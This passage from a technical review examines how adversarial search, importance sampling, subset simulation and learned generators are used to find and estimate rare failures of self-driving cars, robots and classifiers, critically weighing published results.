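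The method depends on the weaker versions failing in ways related to how the final version fails. New training data or a new sensor could break that relation. If early versions of a car ran wide in bends, but the finished version takes bends well and brakes for shadows, the predictor would keep selecting bends to test. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside, so that finding a failure takes at most about twice as many tests as random testing alone.

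### Finding more than one kind of failure

A search that has found one failure often keeps returning to it. Ding and colleagues counter this by lowering the value of failures already learned. They train a generator to produce dangerous scenarios, and they choose new cases by

$$c(x) = r(x) - \gamma\, p(x)$$

where $r(x)$ is the risk, $p(x)$ is how readily the generator already produces $x$, and $\gamma$ sets the balance. Once the generator has learned one group of dangerous cyclist positions, the value of that group falls and the search moves on. The generator's training also favours cyclists that resemble recorded ones, which removed those riding in the opposite direction to real traffic.

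Delecki and colleagues use a diffusion model, a type of neural network that turns random noise into a sample in many small steps. These models are best known for generating images, but theirs generates sequences of disturbances. They simulate a batch of ordinary disturbances, score each run, and train the model to produce disturbances that lead to a requested score. They then request lower scores, simulate the disturbances the model produces, and retrain it on the lowest-scoring part of all the runs so far. They repeat this until the requested score corresponds to a failure.

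One test system was a simulated lunar lander that had to touch down on its pad despite sensor errors. Random sampling took two billion runs to collect about 1,000 failures. The researchers then gave each search method 100,000 runs and measured its coverage, the share of those known failures that had a generated one close by.

| Method | Lander: cases that fail | Lander: coverage | Fighter jet: cases that fail | Fighter jet: coverage |
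|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0% | none | 42% | 34% |

Adaptive stress testing found a likely failure on the lander and repeated it, which is roughly what it is rewarded for. That might satisfy an engineer who wants one example to debug, but it would not satisfy one who wants a list of faults.

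*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to a junction where both cars start from varying positions. When the other car came from the same road as the tested car, random sampling needed 707.2 million runs to find 1,028 collisions. In the same setting, 21% of the diffusion model's samples ended in a collision, while the cross-entropy method found none. With an oncoming car, collisions were far more common under random sampling. The cross-entropy method then had the higher collision rate, 1.30% against 0.48% for the diffusion model, but it covered only 48% of the known failures, while the diffusion model covered 90%.

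The method's advantage over random sampling ranged from about 6 times to almost 150,000 times, not counting training, and was largest where failures were rarest. The failure rates are a poor guide to those of real cars, because the researchers set the sensor noise high enough to produce a workable number of failures.

Coverage is also hard to measure outside such experiments. Compiling the list of lander failures took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. If failures are too rare to collect by brute force, a tester cannot tell whether a search has covered 90% of them or only 43%, the figure Wang and colleagues found for cars coming from the left.

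### Starting from near misses, recorded traffic and crash reports

A tester can start where trouble is already likely instead of searching the whole space. Naziri and Stocco's tool, Foresee, searches simulated drives that ended safely for moments when another road user nearly crossed the car's path. It cuts out about ten seconds around each moment and reruns them with small changes, such as a different model of car or a new steering angle for the nearest vehicle.

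Across two driving systems, Foresee found 122 collisions. The same procedure found 53 when it chose the moments at random and 88 when it used SelfOracle, an earlier tool that looks for unfamiliar camera images. The researchers calculate that Foresee was 2.49 times as fast as random selection and 1.42 times as fast as SelfOracle. Most of the gain over random selection came from one system, InterFuser, where Foresee found 94 collisions compared with 33. On the other, TransFuser, it found 28 compared with 21, which is a very small effect given the variation between runs.

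Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, start from a diffusion model that has learned ordinary traffic from recordings. They steer a few vehicles towards a collision with the tested car and penalise departures from ordinary traffic. A language model first rules out vehicles that could not plausibly interfere, such as most parked cars. On scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset, 60.29% of runs ended in a collision, compared with 51.28% for the best earlier method, Strive. On another dataset, nuPlan, the figures were 78.57% and 57.14%, though the only rival there was the researchers' own extension of an earlier method. (The paper gives the gains as 9.01% and 21.43%, but these are percentage points.)

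Vehicles left the road in 0.14% of the nuScenes runs, compared with 3.31% for Strive, so the extra collisions did not come from cars driving across pavements. But a vehicle can stay on the road and still behave in ways no driver would. Strive is also a fairly weak standard of realism, since Peng and colleagues found that its drivers mostly accelerate into a crash.

Real crash reports can suggest situations that no tester has thought of. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, began with 2,295 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, filed with the American road-safety regulator. Only 235 had a readable description and movements that their simulator could easily reproduce. They sorted these 235 reports into 20 groups and had a language model turn each group into one scenario. Seventeen of the 20 scenarios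 had the right type of road and the right movements. Four of the 20 led to a collision immediately. For the other 16, the model adjusted the scenario once to make it more dangerous, and the gap between the vehicles narrowed in 14.

The tests showed that the driving rule often hit traffic cones, which it detected less often than vehicles. This finding is useful, and a random selection of 20 reports could easily have missed roadworks, which appeared in only nine of the 235. But the study did not compare these scenarios with ones written without the reports, so it is unclear how much the reports contributed. For one group whose descriptions held no useful detail, the language model invented a crash.

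### Failures that do not count

A search for low scores finds failures caused by flaws in the scenario as readily as failures caused by flaws in the system. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an autopilot that must reach a set altitude within 500 seconds. It fails if the pilot holds the nose down with almost no throttle for the first 300 seconds, but no autopilot could climb under those conditions. In image tests, the equivalent is a picture so distorted that people cannot tell what it shows, so there is no correct answer to check the detector against.

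Their method looks for rules that describe such failures. It simulates some tests, fits several statistical models to the scores, and uses the most accurate one so far to predict the results of further tests, many of which then need no simulation. Another algorithm then extracts short rules, such as "nose down and throttle below 0.1", that separate failures from passes. The resulting models predicted the outcome correctly 83% of the time on average, but their predictions of failure were right only 72% of the time.

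A rule that describes the conditions under which a system fails can't establish whether the system is to blame. A real fault that appears only at full throttle would produce an equally neat rule. A person therefore has to judge each rule, and Jodat and colleagues checked the autopilot rule against the aircraft's handbook. They also point out that an invalid input may still call for a safeguard, since pilots make mistakes and sensors break.

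Crashes that no driver could avoid are harder to classify. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car needs 14 metres to stop once it brakes, so braking cannot prevent the collision. A tester can check this by putting a reference driver in the tested car's place and counting the crash as a failure only if the reference driver avoids it. The result depends on when the reference driver takes over. It cannot avoid the crash if it takes over when the pedestrian appears, but if it drives the whole approach, it may slow to 30 km/h beside the van and then need only about 5 metres to stop.

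Parashar and Fan had the language model write a plausible alternative when a report described another driver carelessly rear-ending the automated car. This makes sense if the aim is to test how the car responds to danger ahead. But a car that brakes needlessly makes rear-end crashes more likely, and in their own tests the driving rule braked too early. Unavoidable crashes also injure people, so they belong in any estimate of how often a vehicle crashes, even if they are useless for fixing how it drives.

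Naziri and Stocco describe checks that a replacement vehicle fits its gap and that the simulator allows its movements. These checks rule out impossible scenes but not unavoidable crashes. They call their steering changes slight, yet Foresee picks the new angle at random from the full range the simulator accepts. Some of the failures are still clearly informative. The industrial driving system Apollo swerved too sharply when another vehicle edged into its lane, then began to wobble and hit a wall or a pole. The other vehicle set off the failure, but a better controller would have recovered. Real trials, like those at the GoMentum test track in California, would have to show whether such a failure also happens outside the simulator.

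### When a search finds nothing

The 3/n bound does not apply when a guided search finds no failures, because the search does not draw its cases from the nominal distribution and may have tested only a harmless part of the space. For example, the cross-entropy method found no failures of the lunar lander in 100,000 runs, although Delecki and colleagues had recorded about 1,000.

The value of a search's result depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed. A tester can measure this by planting a known fault, such as making a detector ignore cyclists at dusk, and checking how often the search finds it. Naziri and Stocco made a similar check by applying Foresee's changes at every second of every drive. For the ten-second clips, Foresee found 40% of the collisions that this exhaustive search found, in about a tenth of the time. The exhaustive search was also limited to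 two kinds of change, so if no driver ran a red light in the original drives, neither search would include one who did.

The lowest score also shows how close the system came to failing. A car that never came within 6 metres of a pedestrian is more reassuring than one that passed with 10 centimetres to spare. In a few cases, the score can also prove that similar tests would pass. If the score cannot change by more than 2 for each second that the pedestrian's start shifts, a pass with a score of 3 rules out failures for 1.5 seconds either side. Engineers can sometimes establish such a limit for a simple controller, but rarely a useful one for a neural network that reads camera images.

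### Why failure counts do not rank systems

A search may suit one system's weaknesses better than another's, so comparing two systems with the same search and the same budget may be unfair. Naziri and Stocco report results for three ways of choosing which moments to alter, using the same two driving systems and the same kinds of change.

| How the moments were chosen | Collisions found with InterFuser | Collisions found with TransFuser |
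|---|---|---|
| At random | 33 | 21 |
| Any vehicle or pedestrian nearby | 30 | 34 |
| Foresee's forecast of crossing paths | 94 | 28 |

InterFuser is more than three times as bad as TransFuser by Foresee's count, but slightly better by the count based on nearby road users. Both counts depend on the method used as well as on the driving systems.

Testers also find more failures if they allow less realistic traffic. When Guo and colleagues removed the part of their method that keeps movements feasible, the collision rate rose from 51% to 88% with no change to the tested car, and vehicles left the road about 14 times as often.

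Policies with the same crash rate can have different faults. In the same study, two simple driving policies each crashed in 51.43% of runs. One was hit mostly from the side, because it held its lane while other vehicles cut in, and the other crashed about equally often at the front, side and rear. A third policy crashed half as often, but at a relative speed of 19.7 metres per second, about nine times that of the other two.

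Comparing the safety of systems requires the probability and severity of each failure, not only the number found. Random testing can in principle estimate the probability, but it often cannot distinguish between good systems. Uesato and colleagues tested 50 versions of their humanoid this way, and 36 never fell, so the test could not rank those 36. Their failure predictor did distinguish reliable versions from unreliable ones, but only after they corrected for how often it picked difficult cases.

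## Can tests chosen to cause failure measure how often a system fails?

Tests chosen to cause failure can yield a failure rate if the tester knows how much more often each scenario came up in testing than it does in real use. A failure in a scenario that came up 1,000 times as often should count as a thousandth of a failure, a correction statisticians call importance sampling. Without it, the share of a search's hostile scenarios that end in a collision, say 5%, is not the car's crash rate.

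### Weighting each failure

Let $p(x)$ be the nominal probability of case $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability with which the tester's sampler draws it. If $\mathbf{1}_F(x)$ is 1 when the system fails in $x$ and 0 otherwise, the failure rate is

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x p(x)\,\mathbf{1}_F(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}_F(x)$$

The last expression only multiplies and divides by $q(x)$, which is harmless as long as $q(x)$ is above zero wherever a failure can happen. But it is an average over cases drawn from $q$, so the tester can estimate it from $n$ tests that the sampler chose:

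$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}_F(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose again that one road image in 100,000 shows a cyclist at dusk in front of headlights. A tester uses such scenes in half of 200 tests, and the detector fails on 60 of those 100 images and on 2 of the 100 ordinary ones. It therefore fails in 31% of the tests. Each headlight failure has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, and each ordinary failure about 2. The estimated failure rate is (60 × 0.00002 + 2 × 2)/200, or 2%.

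The 2% figure is rough because nearly all of it comes from two failures. The part due to headlights, 6 in a million, is accurate to within about 10%. A tester would need to collect about 10 million images at random to see 60 such failures.

### A hundred tests instead of a million

If a system fails once in 10,000 cases, a million ordinary tests produce about 100 failures. The estimated failure rate then has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{nP_{\text{fail}}}$, or 10%, where $n$ is the number of tests and $P_{\text{fail}}$ is the probability of failure.

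Now suppose a sampler lands in the failure region half the time, and every failure has the same weight, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. After 100 tests the tester has about 50 failures and an estimate of 0.0002 × 50/100, or 1 in 10,000. The relative standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100}}{0.5} = 10\%$$

so 100 tests are as precise as a million.

Real samplers do worse, because their weights vary. A sampler that favours strange failures over likely ones rarely draws the likely ones and gives them large weights, so the estimate jumps whenever it draws one. Owen (2018) warns in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

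### Failures that the sampler misses

Suppose the system has a second failure region, as likely to occur as the one the sampler covers, so the true failure rate is 2 in 10,000. If the sampler never draws tests from the second region, the 100 tests give the same results as before. The tester still reports a rate of 1 in 10,000, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000. This estimate is half the true rate, and more tests from the same sampler would only narrow the interval around it.

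Testing the neglected region only very occasionally hardly helps. If the sampler reaches it once in 10,000 tests, the estimator is formally unbiased, so its average over many repetitions is correct. But if each repetition has 100 tests, 99% of repetitions never reach the region, and their estimates are half the true failure rate. In the remaining 1%, one failure with a weight of 1 raises the estimate to about 1 in 100, which is fifty times too high. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves a general version of this result, in which the estimate settles well below the true rate while its measured error looks small. In a numerical example from *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021), 1,000 samples almost never reach the neglected region, and the estimate is about 46% too low.

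*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) shows the same problem in a driving test. Its sampler uses a surrogate, a stand-in for the tested car, to predict which manoeuvres by other vehicles are dangerous. When the surrogate was more cautious than the tested car, the estimate did not converge to the true crash rate, because the sampler treated situations the surrogate could handle as harmless even when the tested car would crash in them. The researchers could see the error only because they knew the crash rate from ordinary simulation, which takes about 123 million tests for that car.

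Combining a normal, an aggressive and a cautious surrogate corrected the estimate for all three cars that they tested. The combination needed 27 to 36 times fewer tests than ordinary simulation, or 43 to 46 times fewer after the researchers tuned the mix to each car. (One surrogate was identical to one of the tested cars, which made that case easy.)

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed a general safeguard, which is to draw a fixed share $\epsilon$ of the tests from the nominal distribution itself:

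$$q(x) = \epsilon\,p(x) + (1-\epsilon)\,q'(x)$$

Here $q'$ is the original sampler. Since $q(x)$ is never less than $\epsilon\,p(x)$, no weight can exceed $1/\epsilon$. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* uses the same mixture and says it guarantees complete coverage of the failure states. That guarantee holds only in the long run. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the neglected region in the example above would come up once in 100,000 tests. A tester should therefore search widely for different kinds of failure first and build the sampler from everything the search finds.

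### Traffic trained to cause crashes

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues applied importance sampling to continuous traffic with many vehicles. They first simulated ordinary traffic, based on recordings from two driving studies at the University of Michigan. Every tenth of a second, a model gives each background vehicle a probability for each of 33 manoeuvres (a lane change to either side and 31 levels of braking or acceleration), and the simulation picks one at random according to those probabilities. On a two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about once in 6 million runs of 400 metres each.

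The adversarial version changes this traffic as little as possible. When a crash could happen within about a second, the software picks the most dangerous vehicle and its most dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. A neural network sets the probability of that manoeuvre. The vehicle's other manoeuvres keep their natural probabilities relative to one another, and all other vehicles drive normally.

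The weight of a run is a product over its time steps,

$$W = \prod_{k} \frac{p(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

where $u_k$ is the manoeuvre and $s_k$ the traffic situation at step $k$. Suppose real drivers would cut in at a certain moment with probability 0.001 and the network raises this to 0.2. A run in which the vehicle cuts in gets a factor of 0.005, and a run in which it doesn't gets a factor of about 1.25. Wherever the network leaves the traffic alone, the factor is 1. If it altered every vehicle at every moment, the weight would be a product of thousands of ratios and would vary enormously from run to run.

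Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning. It received no reward for a run without a crash and a penalty for a run with one, and the penalty grew with the weight of the crash. A large weight means that the tests produce that crash too rarely relative to ordinary traffic, so the penalty trains the network to produce it more often. They derived the reward from the variance of the estimate, so maximising the reward also makes the estimate as precise as possible.

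Most of the training data was useless for this purpose because at most moments nothing the other vehicles do can affect the chance of a crash, which is Liu and Feng's curse of rarity. The researchers deleted the uncritical moments and joined the critical ones together, so the outcome of a run affected only the decisions that could have caused it. They prove that this leaves the average training signal unchanged. In an experiment where the network only had to cause crashes, they removed 99.3% of the time steps and 80.5% of whole runs. The network learned the task, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

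The reward penalises only crashes, so a network can also improve its score by keeping penalised crashes out of the tests. When the network trained on runs it had generated, the share of crashes rose but the weighted estimate was too low. The researchers therefore collected the training runs with a fixed sampler, which chose the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time at critical moments.

The table shows how many tests each method needed for a 90% confidence interval of 30% either side of the estimate.

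| Test | Ordinary traffic | Adversarial traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the car crashed in about one in 310 adversarial runs, 20,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed, which is a real but imprecise test of the method. At the ordinary crash rate, the 234 million ordinary runs that Feng and colleagues used for comparison contained only about 37 crashes, so they could confirm the overall rate only to within about a third, and the rate for each type of crash less precisely.

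In the track tests, a real Lincoln drove on two empty test tracks in Michigan while a simulator surrounded it with virtual vehicles. The simulator sent their positions to the car by radio and received the car's position in return, so the virtual vehicles could respond to it. These tests covered the car's planning and control but not its ability to detect other vehicles with its own sensors.

The researchers also replaced the traffic based on recordings with simpler drivers that followed randomised versions of the IDM and a lane-changing rule. The full version would have taken around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group. The top of the reported speed-up range of $10^3$ to $10^5$ comes from the simplified traffic, while the traffic based on recordings gave roughly $10^3$. The university's announcement, Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023),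 says that the method can cut test miles by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000, which is more than any of the simulated results in the table.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates have the same expected value as results from ordinary simulated traffic. The claim does not extend to real roads. If simulated drivers pull in front of other cars half as often as real drivers do, the weighted estimate will converge on the crash rate for that simulated traffic. Feng and colleagues argue that their ordinary traffic represents the real world because it comes entirely from real driving data. That claim needs separate evidence, given the errors that Chen and colleagues found in calibrated driving models. Feng and colleagues also varied only the other vehicles and the road layout, and left out hazards such as bad weather.

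### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Importance sampling requires knowing roughly where the failures are before sampling. Subset simulation instead approaches the failure through a series of less rare events. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) illustrates the principle with coin tosses. Twenty heads in a row come up about once in a million attempts, which is hard to measure directly, but it is easy to measure the chance of one head and raise it to the 20th power.

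For a car approaching a pedestrian, the stages can be shrinking miss distances:

$$P(\text{hit}) = P(d<8)\; P(d<4 \mid d<8)\; P(d<1 \mid d<4)\; P(\text{hit} \mid d<1)$$

The tester doesn't need to know these distances in advance.

1. Draw 1,000 scenarios from the nominal distribution, simulate them and keep the 100 with the smallest miss distances. If the largest of those distances is 8 metres, about 10% of scenarios come closer than that.
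2. Make small random changes to the 100 scenarios until there are 1,000 again, all closer than 8 metres. A procedure called Markov chain Monte Carlo accepts or rejects each change so that likely scenarios stay more common than unlikely ones, in the right proportions.
3. Keep the closest 100 again, which sets the next distance, perhaps 4 metres.
4. Continue until a good share of the scenarios are collisions.

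If each of the four factors is 10%, the collision rate is 1 in 10,000, and the tester has run 3,700 simulations. At best, the relative standard error is about 19%, for which ordinary sampling would need about 280,000 runs. In practice it is larger, because each new scenario resembles the one it came from. (*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) notes this drawback and combines the stages with importance sampling.)

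The method needs a graded score, so it would not work on a robot whose tests record only whether it fell. It can also miss a failure region. Suppose the car hits some pedestrians in grey coats because its detector misses them, but passes pedestrians in slightly lighter coats at a comfortable distance. The tests most similar to these collisions have good scores, so the algorithm discards them at the start and never reaches the collisions.

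### Deep importance sampling

Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, run some tests and use the results to train a small neural network to predict whether a test will pass or fail. An optimisation program then finds the most likely case that the network classes as a failure, and repeatedly adds the most likely one in the part of the failure region not yet covered. The sampler draws new tests from bell curves centred on these points. These final tests run on the real system, and weighting their results corrects for how the tests were sampled.

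The rarer the failures were, the fewer tests the method needed compared with ordinary sampling. For a simulated car with one vehicle cutting in ahead and another close behind, the crash rate was about 2 in 100,000, and ordinary sampling needed 2.4 times as many tests as the method. For a traffic-sign classifier with random noise added to each pixel, the error rate was about 2 in a million, and ordinary sampling needed 43 times as many. With weaker noise, errors were rarer and the factor rose to 659, though the researchers calculated the number of ordinary tests needed instead of running them.

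The traffic-sign estimate is hard to check. Ordinary sampling found one error in 100,000 images, and at the estimated rate a million images would contain about two. The researchers also stopped looking for centres after 72 hours, when they had found 100, although they believed there were far more. The estimate could therefore leave out failures far from those 100 centres.

Arief and colleagues also tested methods that give an upper bound on the failure rate. These methods enlarge the predicted failure region until it includes every case that earlier tests have not shown to be safe. The bound was 5.3 times the estimated crash rate for the car and 14.3 times the estimated error rate for the signs. Choosing the training cases in several rounds reduced these ratios to 2.5 and 9.5. An upper bound is useful when a system must meet a fixed limit, but it is too loose to show which of two good designs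 is safer.

The bound is guaranteed only if making a case more extreme never turns a failure into a pass. A pedestrian crossing the road doesn't meet this condition. Someone who sets off a second later than planned may be hit, while someone who sets off five seconds later reaches the road after the car has gone.

### Failure shares in published tests

Many studies of rare failures do not attempt the correction. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck, and the researchers added errors to the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position. They found no collisions in 2,000 ordinary runs. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, and the diffusion method of Delecki and colleagues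 did so in 3.1%.

The paper shows that these searches work on a much better planner than earlier studies used. (The IDM, a common test subject, crashed in 40.1% of ordinary runs.) But neither percentage is a crash rate, and despite the paper's title, Warner and colleagues do not compute one. By the 3/n bound, the ordinary runs show only that the rate is below about 0.15% for this manoeuvre and these measurement errors. The collisions found by adaptive stress testing required far less likely errors than the collisions found by the diffusion method. The natural logarithm of their probability was lower by almost 1,400 on average, and each unit divides the probability by about 2.7. If weighted properly, those collisions would add almost nothing to the rate.

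Even a weighted estimate would not have given the crash rate on the road, because the researchers did not measure the truck's real sensor errors. They assumed the errors followed a bell curve set at the limit of what a specification would allow. They reason that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe, which is sensible if smaller errors are always less dangerous. But their model penalises each moment's error separately, so it treats an error to the left that lasts several seconds as extremely unlikely, even though a slightly misaligned sensor would produce one continuously.

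In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Li, Sifakis and colleagues criticise studies that report failure rates without evidence of statistical validity. One example is the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems in simulation, which adds up failures from easy, difficult and abnormal situations with no explanation of how the mix relates to real-world frequencies. Another is DoppelTest, a testing tool that generated 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents. Only four of the 52 were distinct, and the rest differed in objects that had no effect on the tested car. If the tool's sampling probabilities were known, the results could be weighted to correct for this repetition, but without them neither 52 out of 330 nor 4 out of 330 is a crash rate.

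Anyone who publishes a weighted rate should therefore state both distributions and how evenly the weights are spread. A common measure is the effective number of failures,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where the sums run over the failures. In the cyclist example, it is 2, although the detector failed on 62 images. A low value exposes an estimate that rests on a few heavy weights. A high value does not rule out a missed region, since the sampler that found only half the failures would have scored a perfect 50 out of 50.

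### Where the probabilities come from

Every weight has the nominal probability $p(x)$ in its numerator. If the tester believes that headlights appear behind a cyclist at dusk in one of every 10,000 images, but the true figure is one in 100,000, the estimated rate of headlight failures will be ten times too high. The tester can find this mistake by counting how often the scene occurs on real roads, but not by running more simulated tests.

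Counting how often a scene occurs takes less data than counting failures. If the scene appears in one of every 100,000 images, a team needs about 96 examples, or roughly 10 million images, to measure its frequency to within 20%. If the detector fails on 1% of such scenes, collecting 96 failures would take about a billion images. The team can avoid collecting 100 times as many images by using simulation to measure how often the detector fails on such scenes.

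Testers often try to reduce the data they need further by measuring how often each condition occurs and multiplying the frequencies, but this works only if the conditions are independent. If dusk makes up 1% of images and oncoming headlights appear in 1%, multiplication gives one image in 10,000 with both. Drivers switch their headlights on as it gets dark, however, and if every image with headlights were taken at dusk, the true figure would be one in 100. The estimated rate of failures caused by this combination would then be too low by a factor of 100. To avoid this error, the tester needs data on how often conditions occur together, and those data quickly become scarce as more conditions are combined.

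Data are scarcest for reckless driving, so a traffic model has to extrapolate its probability from milder behaviour. The estimated frequency of the most important crashes can then depend on the least certain values of $p(x)$.

The tester can recalculate the weights for a different nominal distribution without rerunning the simulations, provided the sampler covered the relevant cases. The same tests can give one failure rate for a city where few people cycle at dusk and another for a city where many do. If the frequency of reckless lane changes is known only to within a factor of five, the tester can calculate the failure rate at both ends of that range and publish both figures.

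## Can learned generators replace hand-built simulators?

Learned generators can partly replace hand-built simulators. Several give roughly the same ranking of robot or driving software as real tests do, and they can produce scenes that nobody has modelled by hand. They are much less reliable at predicting how and when a system fails, which is what active probing is meant to discover.

The main attraction of learned generators is that they save labour. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* that matching a conventional simulator's images to a real robot's cameras can take months.

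### Driving through a recorded scene

One kind of generator turns a recorded drive into a three-dimensional scene that a camera can view from new positions. In Gaussian splatting, a common method, the scene consists of soft-edged coloured blobs, often millions of them. To compute a pixel, the software goes through the blobs along the line of sight, from nearest to farthest, and adds up

$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

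where $c_i$ is a blob's colour, $\alpha_i$ is its opacity, and the product is the share of light that the nearer blobs let through. An optimiser adjusts the blobs until the computed images match the recorded ones. (Other methods of neural rendering store the scene in a neural network instead.)

The resulting scene looks like the real street, and a driving system can steer its own course through it. *LaWanle* (2026) contrasts such scenes with those in CARLA, a driving simulator whose game-engine images and few scripted scenes let a system overfit to the simulator.

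However, the recording determines the blobs only where the camera looked. If the tested car swerves three metres to the left, its camera may see a stretch of pavement that a parked van hid throughout the recording. No image shows that stretch, so the reconstruction may contain a hole or a smear there. Waymo (2026) describes this weakness of Gaussian splatting in its announcement *The Waymo World Model*, and says it occurs when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one. This is a problem for active probing because a failing car often leaves the recorded path. The images then get worse during the failures that testers are looking for, and the smear itself may cause detection errors.

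Lighting is also hard to change in the basic method. The blobs' colours include the daylight from the original recording, so a tester can't change noon to dusk with one setting.

### Generating records for small groups

Another kind of generator learns from many examples and produces new ones. It can change more than a reconstruction can, but it has no scene file to guarantee that the label is correct. If a tester requests a cyclist in fog and the generator leaves the cyclist out, a detector that correctly reports an empty road will fail the test.

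van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, generate rows of a table, such as patients' records, to test models on groups too small to measure. Their method, 3S Testing (synthetic data for subgroup and shift testing), has three steps.

1. Train a generator on the real test set. The researchers use CTGAN, in which one neural network produces records while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other.
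2. Request many records from the small group. The generator produces each record complete with its label.
3. Run the model under test on these records and compute its accuracy.

The generator sees only the records that the tester already had, and the gain comes from those outside the small group. If age affects survival in much the same way in every group, the generator can learn that relationship from the whole table and needs the small group's records only to learn how that group differs.

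A learned generator improves the accuracy estimate for a small group only if its own error is smaller than the sampling error from using the real records alone. With 10 real records and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 9.5 percentage points, so even a mediocre generator can do better. With 1,000 records, the standard error is 0.9 points, which few generators will beat. If the small group doesn't follow the general pattern in the data, the generator's estimate will be wrong no matter how many records it produces.

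To check their estimates, van Breugel and colleagues held back 19,600 real records as a stand-in for the truth, compared with 2,100 in the test set. They report that across five medical and financial datasets, 3S's estimates for small groups were generally closer to the truth than estimates from the real test records alone. For groups defined by two features, such as young women, the average error was 11.9 points with 3S and 20.3 with the real test records.

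The second figure, 20.3, is puzzling because the researchers counted only groups with at least 100 records, for which chance alone should produce an average error of no more than about 4 points in accuracy. Something other than small samples must explain most of the error, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well 3S solves that problem.

Another of their results shows that 3S can do worse than real data. On American census records, its average error was between 1 and 3 points for the three smallest racial groups but 17.6 points for the second-largest group, which made up 9% of the records. A test set of 2,100 would contain about 190 people from that group, and their real records alone should give an error of about 2 points. Two other types of generator were off by 16 to 38 points on every group. The researchers choose between generators by comparing the synthetic data as a whole with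 real data. This comparison identified the best of the three but cannot reveal a large error in one group.

3S can also estimate how a model would perform in a different population. The tester specifies how a few features will change, and the generator fills in the rest of each record. This assumes that the other features depend on the specified ones in the same way as before. In one test, van Breugel and colleagues trained seven models on American prostate-cancer patients and used 3S to predict their accuracy on British ones, giving the generator only a few features of the British patients. The average error was 2.3 points, compared with 25.8 for the American test set and 18.0 for American data resampled to resemble British patients. 3S also ranked the models correctly. The assumption failed when the generator had only one British feature, and the estimates improved as the researchers added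 more.

In a similar test on Covid patients from two regions of Brazil, 3S had an average error of 4.5 points, compared with 22.6 for the unadjusted data. But for one of the models, a neural network, 3S was off by 17.8 points, while a specialised method that used more data from the new region was off by 3.3.

To express uncertainty, the researchers train $K$ generators from different random starting points and get an accuracy $A_k$ from each. They report the mean $\bar{A}$ plus or minus two standard deviations, where

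$$s^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(A_k - \bar{A}\right)^2$$

With five or ten generators, these intervals contained the true accuracy more often than intervals from resampling the real records, and they were narrower. For groups with fewer than 10 records, the intervals spanned 10 to 20 points, and the researchers recommend collecting more data for those groups.

The interval measures how much the generators' results differ, which doesn't always reflect how wrong they are. If all ten records in a group come from one hospital, every generator will learn that hospital's peculiarities, and their results may be nearly the same but wrong.

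### Generating what happens next

A world model generates the consequences of actions, so it can support a closed-loop test. In the driving tests that *WorldLens* (2025) describes, the simulator updates the car's position after each control signal, and the world model generates the next frame from the new position.

*X-World 1.6* (2026) begins each run with a real recording of the moments before a failure and then switches to generated images. A developer can use it to check whether new software repeats an old mistake. The simulator calculates the car's movement separately from the images, so a request for snow would not make the car skid unless someone also changed the calculation of the car's grip on the road.

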